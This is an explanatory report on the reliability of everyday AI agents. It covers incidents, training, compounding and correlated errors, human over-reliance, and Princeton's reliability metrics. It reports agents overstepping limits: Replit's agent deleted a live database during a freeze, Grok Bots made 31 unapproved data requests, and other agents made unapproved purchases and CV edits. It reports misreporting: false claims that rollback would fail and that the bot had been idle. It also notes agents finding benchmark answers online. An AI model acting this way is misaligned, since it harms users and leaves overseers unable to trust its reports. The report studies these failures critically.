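# Reliable AI agents in daily life: assuring their training and catching their failures

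## What AI agents are and what it means for them to be reliable

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as mail, web browsers, payment services or code. A trained network, called the model, chooses the agent's words and actions. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent sends messages, fills in forms and makes payments itself. In the late summer of 2026, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Meta both released agents for everyday errands, and reports of mishaps followed within weeks.

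### Bank balances in the company chat

Shane Mac, who runs the startup XMTP Labs, had been using SpaceXAI's agent, Grok Bot, since August. One bot, which he named "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts, and a second, "Chief of Staff", had access to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. In early October 2026 an employee alerted him to a message in a team channel. The message showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and his recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. Other executives could read it for about two hours, according to *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, a report by the Austrian outlet Heute that draws on the German magazine t3n.

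Engineers distinguish between faults, failures and harm, which people don't usually separate in everyday speech. A fault is a defect in the system. A failure is the wrong behaviour that people encounter when the fault takes effect. Harm is the damage the failure does to somebody. In Mac's case, the failure was that private figures went to a company channel. The harm was limited to embarrassment and lost privacy, partly because the agent had read-only access and could not move money.

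The fault is much harder to identify. In the Journal's account, the agent mixed up chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote that it "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". In Heute's version, the finance agent, which had no access to Slack, passed the material to the other agent, which then treated the title "CFO" as a reason to post among the executives. Mac also says there that nobody had asked for the post at all, which is hard to reconcile with an ambiguous instruction. The summary of Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes the leak to the agents' sharing one cloud computer, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) does describe bots that share a computer. These explanations could all be true. Mac reports that the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem, but it matters a good deal which problem the team fixed, because a mix-up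 of names and a lack of separation between two agents need different repairs.

A milder case from the same Journal story shows how the three differ. Shalini Dinesh, a mother in Austin, had Muse, Meta's agent, organise her son's birthday party. Two of the invited children had the same first name, and the agent merged them into one guest. The fault would have stayed hidden if all the names had been different. Here it caused a failure, which Dinesh caught on the guest list before any child went without a place.

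### How one request becomes many steps

An agent has a model, a set of instructions, some tools, and a program that runs them in a cycle. The instructions are ordinary text, made up of the maker's standing rules, the user's request, and any notes the system has kept from earlier. The program sends this text to the model, which produces more text, sometimes a reply to the user but often a request to use a tool, such as "search the calendar for Friday evening". The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program stops the cycle.

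A request to "book dinner for Friday" may turn into a calendar search, a web search, a look at three menus, a booking form, a confirmation and a new calendar entry. Each result shapes the next action, so a misreading at the second step can affect all the later ones. The user typically sees only the request and the outcome. According to the Journal story, agents leave out the steps in between for convenience; they usually ask permission before major actions such as purchases or deletions, but otherwise act mostly on their own. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, had an agent book her a restaurant table on a night when it already had a record of her other plans. She learned of the booking after it was made and had to have the agent ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a person.

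Agents in newer products do more of their work out of users' sight. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes agents that persist across sessions and start work without a prompt. People at the company often run several bots in parallel and have one manage the others, according to the launch announcement quoted in Tsai's *Grok Bot* (2026). Some of an agent's instructions then come from another agent, and no person has read them.

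A report from November 2026 gives an idea of how much can go on unseen. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* relays findings by NewCore, a security company that routes its employees' agents through a checkpoint. Over five days two Grok Bots made 31 requests for mail, calendars, chats and other services that their owners had not approved, some of them while the owners' laptops were switched off. The checkpoint blocked all 31. One employee had turned down the bot's offers of recurring work four times in an afternoon, and the bot had agreed to stop offering. SpaceXAI attributed the requests to a built-in background check-in, which organisations can now disable but which stays on by default. (NewCore sells this kind of protection, so it had a reason to publicise the episode, though SpaceXAI did confirm where the requests came from.)

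When an employee asked the bot about the requests, it replied that it had been idle overnight. An agent's account of its own conduct is generated by the same model as everything else it writes, rather than read from a log, and is only as good as the information the model has at that moment. The same caution applies to the apology Mac received from his agent ("That's on me").

### Where the behaviour comes from

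Developers usually train the model behind an agent in three stages, though they often mix and repeat them.

The model first learns from text. A training program takes passages from an enormous collection of writing and has the model estimate, at each point, which word (strictly, which fragment of a word) comes next. The program then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to give the word that actually came next a higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue a recipe, a legal letter or a computer program, but it does not yet have any particular tendency to do what people ask.

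Next, the model learns from examples. Developers collect demonstrations that pair a request with a good reply or, for an agent, with the whole chain of tool uses needed to complete a task such as making a booking. They adjust the model much as before, but on far less text, chosen more carefully, and it learns to imitate how a helpful assistant behaves.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks itself in a training environment, such as a mock shop or a mailbox full of invented mail. A grader (a program, another model or a person) gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored higher. Because nobody has to demonstrate the right steps, the method is powerful for long tasks, but a model trained on a faulty reward learns the wrong behaviour just as efficiently.

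Developers can put a rule such as "keep personal finances out of company channels" into a model's instructions, and they can reward behaviour that fits it, but nobody writes the rule into the network itself. Training produces a very long list of numbers, billions of them in a large model, and any one action depends on a great many of them together. If an ordinary program sends a message to the wrong place, an engineer can find the line of code that chose the destination, whereas a choice made by the model has no such line behind it. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a network, but nobody can read through one and list everything it will do. Developers therefore learn about a model mostly by watching it behave, which they can do in only a sample of the situations it will meet.

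This holds for the model but not for the rest of the agent. The permissions, the approval screens and the program that runs the cycle are conventional software, which people can inspect line by line. Benning's agent once bought her a bikini that she says she never approved. By her account, credit card purchases trigger an approval link, but this one used store credit and so bypassed it. If she is right, the agent's maker could find that gap by reading the code. The merged birthday guests look more like the result of learned behaviour, which the developer would have to fix by changing the training or the instructions and then testing whether the change had worked.

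### Reliability and its neighbours

Reliability means doing the intended task correctly and repeatably under the conditions of use, with failures that are foreseeable and limited. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take the requirement about failures from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They criticize the usual tests because an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

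Two agents can each get 90 errands in 100 right and still differ in how useful they are. Suppose the first fails whenever a purchase involves store credit and never otherwise, while the second fails one time in ten on any kind of errand. The first is far more useful to an owner who knows its weakness, because they can make the store-credit purchases by hand and leave the rest to the agent. The owner of the second has to check all 100 errands. The first agent's pattern only helps once somebody has found it, since until then its failures look random too. Benning says her own agent works perfectly 90% of the time, and her two complaints seem to be one of each kind. The bikini mistake would presumably happen again with store credit, whereas nothing obvious distinguishes the dinner booking from other errands.

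Capability is also different from reliability. An agent may be able to plan a trip through three countries but occasionally book the wrong date for no visible reason. It is more capable but less reliable than an agent that only adds appointments to a calendar and gets every one right. Rabanser and colleagues likewise write that improving capability "does not automatically improve reliability".

Safety, in the ordinary sense, means keeping harm within acceptable limits, whether or not the task gets done. An agent that fills a shopping basket but cannot pay is fairly safe and not much use as a buyer. An agent that carries out a thief's instructions flawlessly does its task with great consistency and is dangerous. (Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" more narrowly, for how bad the consequences are when an agent breaks its constraints, and they set deliberate attacks aside.)

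People trust a system when they rely on it, and a system is trustworthy when it deserves that reliance. Either can exist without the other. Mac trusted his agents after some weeks without trouble. But PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) dates SpaceXAI's announcement of the bank connection to 26 September, so if he used that feature, the riskiest part of his set-up was less than two weeks old when the story broke. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love the help but trusts none of the agents on the market with his mail, bank details or health records. He may be right, but how trustworthy the agents are doesn't depend on whether he trusts them.

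Surveys of confidence also don't measure how often an AI is right. In The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*, 92% of US adults who shop with AI were confident in its recommendations, and 9% would let it buy gifts without reviewing each one. Those answers are reasonably consistent, since people can dismiss a bad recommendation at a glance but lose money on a bad purchase.

Assurance would properly connect trust to trustworthiness. It is justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements, backed by evidence that others can examine. Mac's quiet weeks do not provide assurance, because they covered only the situations that happened to arise. A message from the maker saying it has fixed the problem does not provide it either. Assurance would need a written requirement (for example, that data from a personal account never reaches a company channel), tests of that requirement,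 and results that someone other than the maker can examine.

### How far agents have entered daily life

Chatbots are now common in the United States, though the figures vary with the question asked. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 49% of adults used them in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, but the wording of the question changed in between. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May, 65% had used a language model in the previous week. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026), written for a technology industry association, reported in November that 75% had ever used generative AI and 30% used it daily.

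Survey estimates of how many people use AI agents differ widely. In a June survey of 7,675 US adults, 8% used agents and 40% were willing to hand over at least one everyday task (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* put weekly use at 68% in October. Many of the October respondents were probably counting ordinary chatbots as agents, because the 68% figure is higher than Pew's share for chatbots of any kind and close to Rainie and Anderson's for language models. The release of Grok Bot and Muse between the two surveys cannot explain the gap. Companies that sell related services published both surveys, and the June report does not disclose how it defined an agent for respondents.

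Counts of users are firmer, although they come from the makers. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). About a month and a half later, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that it had passed 10 million users in the United States and Canada, or roughly one adult in thirty. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* adds that about a quarter of them used it daily and more than a quarter had shopped with it, spending over $200 per purchase on average. Many of the 10 million may only have tried it, since internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from some weeks after the launch, showed just over 3 million people prompting it at least once a week. Grok Bot is smaller, with 418,000 weekly users in mid-September, according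 to a Bloomberg figure cited by PYMNTS. Although these users are a small share of the public, their agents can reach many mailboxes.

### What users worry about

The largest body of testimony on what people fear from AI predates these products. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that unreliability was the most cited concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

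The ranking calls for some caution because Claude both asked the questions and sorted the answers, all the respondents were active Claude users, and each could raise several concerns (2.3 on average). Respondents often mentioned unreliability alongside another worry rather than as their main one, and concern about jobs was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall. The category also consists largely of wrong answers, such as invented facts and fake citations, and the work of checking them, so it provides little direct evidence about agents that take wrong actions.

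Still, most of these fears came from first-hand experience. Anthropic also compared the benefits and harms people described when AI helps with decisions. In that comparison, 37% described unreliability as a harm and 22% described better decisions as a benefit. It was the only one of five such comparisons in which more people described the harm than the benefit. Of those who raised the harm, 79% had experienced it themselves.

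## Why growing reliance turns small error rates into a safety problem

Even if an agent gets 99 steps in 100 right, there are four reasons to treat its remaining errors as a safety problem. Errors compound over the steps of a task. Growing use multiplies the failures, some of which are irreversible. Copies of one model share its defects, so their failures tend to coincide. And people check a system less carefully as it improves. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

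### Errors over a long task

Suppose each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance that all t steps succeed is then p^t. At 99% per step, 50 steps all succeed about 61% of the time and 100 steps about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that a task with success probability s can be ln(s)/ln(p) steps long, where ln is the natural logarithm. For even odds, that gives 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows much longer tasks. But to finish a 50-step task 99 times in 100, an agent can make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

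The formula assumes that steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Neither is quite true of real agents, and dropping these assumptions can change the result a lot. If an agent catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its effective accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. More tasks also succeed when errors cluster. At 99% accuracy per step, ten tasks of 50 steps contain five errors on average, and if all five fall in the same task, the other nine succeed.

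An error at one step can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, supplied one word per turn, and had the models keep a running total of the matching numbers, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step almost perfectly right, yet even the best in that test had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Bigger models showed the same effect, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not, so it may matter little for newer agents.

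Relying on an agent also means relying on the software around the model, which often condenses the earlier record on long tasks to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, points out that a method tuned to keep what the task needs may drop a safety constraint that doesn't come up again until the agent breaks it.

The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time explained METR's results fairly well. On that model, doubling the length of a task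 squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task reaches 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord took the fit as a hint that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since dropped the hypothesis of a constant failure rate and now thinks that failure becomes less likely the further an agent gets through a task. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. Hamilton (2026) likewise argues that even the best systems have a minimum rate of random error on short tasks. METR's figures also suggest that the failure rate declines, because the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by more than the factor of about three that a constant rate would produce. This is a problem for personal agents, because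 many everyday errands are short.

Whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task is unsettled. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot settle it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same pattern as a falling risk. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. For the five most advanced models in one METR release, they suggested, if anything, a rising risk, but this result rests on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and it did not clearly hold in a later release.

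This dispute does not affect the basic finding that agents fail more often at longer tasks. How much repair helps probably depends on whether a mistake produces a visible sign. When a bug crashes a program, the agent sees an error message, but a restaurant booking for the wrong Friday returns the same confirmation as a correct one. After reading transcripts of failed runs, the METR team judged that newer models adapt to their mistakes far better than older ones, which tended to repeat them, but still struggle where feedback is unclear.

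### A small rate and many users

If people hand agents ten million tasks a day and one in a thousand fails, 10,000 tasks fail each day. The number of tasks is plausible, given that Muse passed 10 million users within weeks of its launch, but the failure rate is hypothetical.

Wider use of an agent does not seem to make things worse for the average user. If the agent fails at one task in a thousand, someone who delegates ten tasks a day meets a failure about once in a hundred days, however many other people use it, and 9,990,000 of every ten million tasks still get done. Scale matters more for failures that are rare and severe. A failure that strikes one task in a million has about one chance in a thousand of turning up in a test of a thousand tasks, so a careful maker could easily release the agent without having seen it. Once people delegate ten million tasks a day, that failure happens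 about ten times a day.

The harm from those ten failures depends on what the agent could access and whether anyone can reverse the damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025), citing his posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback (restoring an earlier saved version) would not work.

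That was false. Lemkin ignored the advice, performed the rollback and got his data back, according to the software engineer Vanlightly. Replit's documentation, quoted in the trade publication The Stack, describes a rollback that covers database changes. The deletion was reversible because somebody had already built a way to reverse it. If Lemkin had gone on believing the wrong answer about recovery, that answer might have done more lasting damage than the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. All three change the software around the model, and they would limit the damage even if the model still chose the wrong command.

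Personal agents often take actions that cannot be undone, as when Shane Mac's colleagues saw his bank balances. Other failures can be undone only until somebody acts on them. According to the Bulgarian news site Investor.bg, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, Vanessa Culver asked Claude to add some keywords to the top of her CV. Claude also changed the name of her university, removed her master's degree and altered the dates of several jobs. Such an error does almost no harm if the CV's owner reads the file before an employer does, but otherwise it could keep her from getting the job.

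### One model, many copies

Unlike human assistants, who each have their own habits, a thousand copies of an agent all run on the same trained network, so a fault from training is present in every copy and takes effect under the same conditions.

An average failure rate hides this. If the ten million daily tasks in the illustration fail independently of one another, the count stays within a few hundred of 10,000 every day. Now suppose that the agent never fails except on the one day in the year when a widely used payment page changes its layout, and that 3.65 million tasks fail on that day. Over the year the average is still 10,000 a day. But banks and help desks that could cope with a steady 10,000 would have no hope of coping with 3.65 million at once. (Sharing a model has an advantage here as well, since the maker can repair every copy with one update, provided it finds the fault.)

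Using agents from several companies should spread the risk if their models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models on one and 349 on the other. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where chance would give 33%. On the second, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Errors were somewhat more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

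Asking several models and taking the majority answer helps less when the models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself.

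In a simulated job market, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When every firm ranked CVs with a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, the share would have been 0.3%. Part of that gap is probably legitimate, because random choice ignores merit and any competent recruiter would turn down a poor match.

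There are other reasons for caution about these numbers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, often with the same answer. The official answer key may be wrong for some of those questions. Exam questions are also very different from errands. Agents by different makers may well fail on the same payment page, but tests of agents at work would be needed to show it.

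### What happens to checking

People can catch an agent's mistakes only if they look for them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They ran three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania with 1,372 participants, who worked on seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately and a correct one that takes some thought. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the others, always with a short explanation.

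In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. People with the chatbot had an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

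The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than people with unlimited time, but followed faulty advice about as often (72.3% versus 74.6%). This result does not match Investor.bg's account of the study, in which time pressure made people more likely to accept AI answers. In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice, compared with 20.0% among the others, but still followed more than half of it.

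The experiments did not test whether people check less as AI improves, because the chatbot was right about half the time throughout and was not compared with a more reliable one. They offer only indirect evidence. Participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, and feedback that exposed errors made people more careful. It seems reasonable to infer that people grow less careful when they rarely see an error. Pratik Verma, whose company Okahu sells tools for managing AI systems, similarly argues in Investor.bg that a system that is mostly right is the most dangerous, because users learn to distrust one that is always wrong. An owner who delegates ten tasks a day to an agent that fails one time in ten will see about one mistake a day. If the agent fails one time in a thousand, three months can pass without a mistake, and reading every confirmation starts to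 seem like a waste of time.

Checking an agent less doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. Suppose an agent errs on 10% of tasks and its owner catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If a better agent errs on 1% and the owner stops checking, 1% go wrong unnoticed, which is only half as many even though the agent makes a tenth of the errors. If the better agent still erred on 5% of tasks, the owner would have been safer with the old one. Severe errors also need to be counted separately, because an owner who has stopped checking will miss a wrong payment as readily as a misspelt name.

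### Compared with whom?

People forget dinner plans and delete files by mistake too, so an agent that fails one errand in a hundred may still do better than its owner. Shaw and Nave's first experiment supports this. Participants with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 45.8% for those without it.

A fair comparison would set the agent against whoever would otherwise do the job, such as a tired parent for a party invitation or an accountant for a tax return. Both would do the same tasks, including the awkward ones, with the checks they would get in ordinary life. The comparison would weight errors by how much harm they do. It would also record whether they were scattered or happened all at once, because an agent used by many people could make the same mistake for all of them at the same time, which is unlikely when people do the job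 separately.

Task length also matters. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about half the time when the work took an hour and a half. Ord calculates that with a constant failure rate they would succeed on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though the pattern could also come from averaging over people of different ability. If the first explanation is right, comparing an agent with people on short errands would overstate how well it would compare on a long project.

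How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether a person reviews its output. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues sent to a US government standards centre, distinguishes augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. For autonomous work where failures could be catastrophic, they think 99.9% to 99.999% reliability will probably be necessary, and they wrote in March 2026 that no current agent came close. At 99.9%, the one-in-a-thousand failure rate from the illustration, ten million tasks a day would still produce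 10,000 failures, compared with 100 at 99.999%. An agent that moves money without review might need to meet that standard, though one that books tables plainly does not.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper* that they could be wrong about how long agents will take to become reliable. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. They doubt this projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

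They also write that reviewed tools get a reliability "discount", meaning that they can be less reliable because somebody looks at the output. This is justified only if the review catches errors, and the Pennsylvania results suggest that review is often less effective than it appears. A single product can also have some actions reviewed and others not, as apparently happened when Annica Benning's agent made a purchase with store credit that skipped the approval step. Approval prompts can keep a person involved, but if the owner taps "approve" without reading, the agent is effectively unreviewed.

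## How an agent's reliability is measured

Developers often report only the share of test tasks an agent completed when it tried each one once. That number doesn't show whether a second try would have gone the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was therefore near 50%, and a reader who saw only that figure might think the agent had an even chance of success on every task.

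### Success in every run, or in at least one

Testers can measure how consistently an agent succeeds by running each task several times. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can generate eight versions of a program and keep one that works. When an agent sends mail or pays bills, every run takes effect, so pass^k is more useful to its owner.

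If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k equals p^k and pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 90% success rate then has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%, and a pass@8 of nearly 100%.

Real runs often depart from this formula, as Gupta (2025) points out in *ReliabilityBench*. One reason is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the GPT-5 agent always succeeds on the easiest third of its tasks, always fails on the hardest third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average is 50%, its pass^8 about 33.5% and its pass@8 about 66.5%. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on every run would have the same average, but a pass^8 of 0.4% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the runs to measure pass^k, because they can't calculate it from the average alone.

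In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) tested OpenAI models on 41 university data-science questions, with 100 runs per question. On medium-difficulty questions about charts and hard ones about predictive models, GPT-4o gave fully correct and failed answers almost equally often. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it was answering questions rather than working as an agent. In 2024, Yao and colleagues released tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, and introduced pass^k, which measures how likely an agent is to succeed on all of k runs of a task. Gupta cites their finding that agents that succeed on 60% of single runs may succeed only 25% of the time when several runs must all succeed.

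A pass^k score depends on k, so a result for four runs can't be compared with one for eight. The score also doesn't distinguish an erratic agent from an incapable one, since both score low.

### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to separate reliability from capability. They split four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

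Outcome consistency is one of four measures of consistency. Its score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Three successes in five runs give (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04, and four give 0.36. Five successes and five failures both give 1, because the outcome is the same every time. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will average 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same outcome by chance.

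The first version of this metric contained a mistake. The formula in Princeton's *Methodology* compares the spread of the results with the largest spread possible at that success rate, but with five runs it makes the first figure 25% too large. Every task with mixed results therefore scored below zero, and the software changed the score to zero, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. Four readers noticed this independently, and the Princeton team describes the correction in its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public page with current results.

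Two further metrics compare the actions an agent takes when it succeeds. The first compares how often the agent uses each kind of action, regardless of order. The second takes the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, divides that number by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose an agent checks the calendar, reads the menus and books a table, but next time reads the menus before checking the calendar. It scores a perfect 1 on the first metric and 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, on the second. The last consistency metric measures how much cost, time and other resources vary between runs. If they typically vary by a quarter of their average, the score is e^(−0.25), or about 0.78.

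The researchers measure predictability by asking the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. Calibration measures how closely this confidence matches the results. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. To score calibration, the researchers group tasks by stated confidence, average the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups, and subtract that average from 1. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, and confidence ratings given at random would score 0.5.

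An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. If it succeeds at 80% of tasks and states 80% confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is no better than guessing, so it couldn't use its confidence to decide when to ask its owner for help. The third metric, the Brier score, combines both. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent in this example scores 0.84.

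Each robustness metric is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its success rate under normal conditions, capped at 1. Researchers test three changes separately: tools that sometimes return errors, data in a different format, and requests reworded to mean the same thing. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% when someone rephrases its instructions scores 0.9 on that metric.

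To measure safety, a language model checks the record of each run for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The severity metric covers only tasks with a violation and weights each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues exclude it because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They instead treat safety as a constraint, so good scores elsewhere can't offset any decline in it. Their reasoning is sound, but their own safety score has a similar problem. It gives 0.99 both to an agent that commits a violation of the highest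 severity in 1% of tasks and to one that commits a violation of the lowest severity in 4% of them. Anyone choosing an agent to handle money would want to see the number of severe violations separately.

### The tests and their faults

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two existing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring the results). GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. In tau-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds, changes and cancellations.

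Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where the model allowed it. Some variation remains even at zero, because tiny rounding differences depend on what else the provider's computers are processing. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task, changed data formats and tool names, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing.

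Both benchmarks had faults. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 and compared the results with those for the full set. Without the faulty tasks, accuracy rose considerably, and safety and predictability improved for almost every agent. A wrong key lowers measured predictability because it makes an agent that is sure of a correct answer look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gets a task right five times against a wrong key is marked wrong every time and so scores a perfect 1 for consistency.

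On GAIA, the team found that agents could reach the official answers during some runs, for instance by finding copies of the test online. It closed the gaps it knew of. It also found that every task with an Excel file had failed because the test software lacked a component. Such errors can make an agent look better or worse than it is, and the team found these only because it audited its own software.

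### What the Princeton tests found

In November 2026 Princeton's tracker listed 15 agents with accuracies between 16.7% and 80.0% and overall reliability between 0.69 and 0.87.

| Dimension | Metric | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | Kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
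| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | Tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Rephrased requests | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Safety | Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Safety | Severity | 0.39 | 0.88 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency is low across agents, which often fail at tasks they are able to solve. The most accurate agent scores 0.85 for consistency. Each task that succeeds in some runs and fails in others loses either 0.64 or 0.96 points, so a score of 0.85 means that roughly 16% to 23% of tasks had mixed results, which would be a lot for a personal agent. If this agent had the same 80% chance of success on every task, its score would be only about 0.49. Most of its failures must therefore fall on the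 same tasks each time, and an owner could in principle learn to avoid those tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run.

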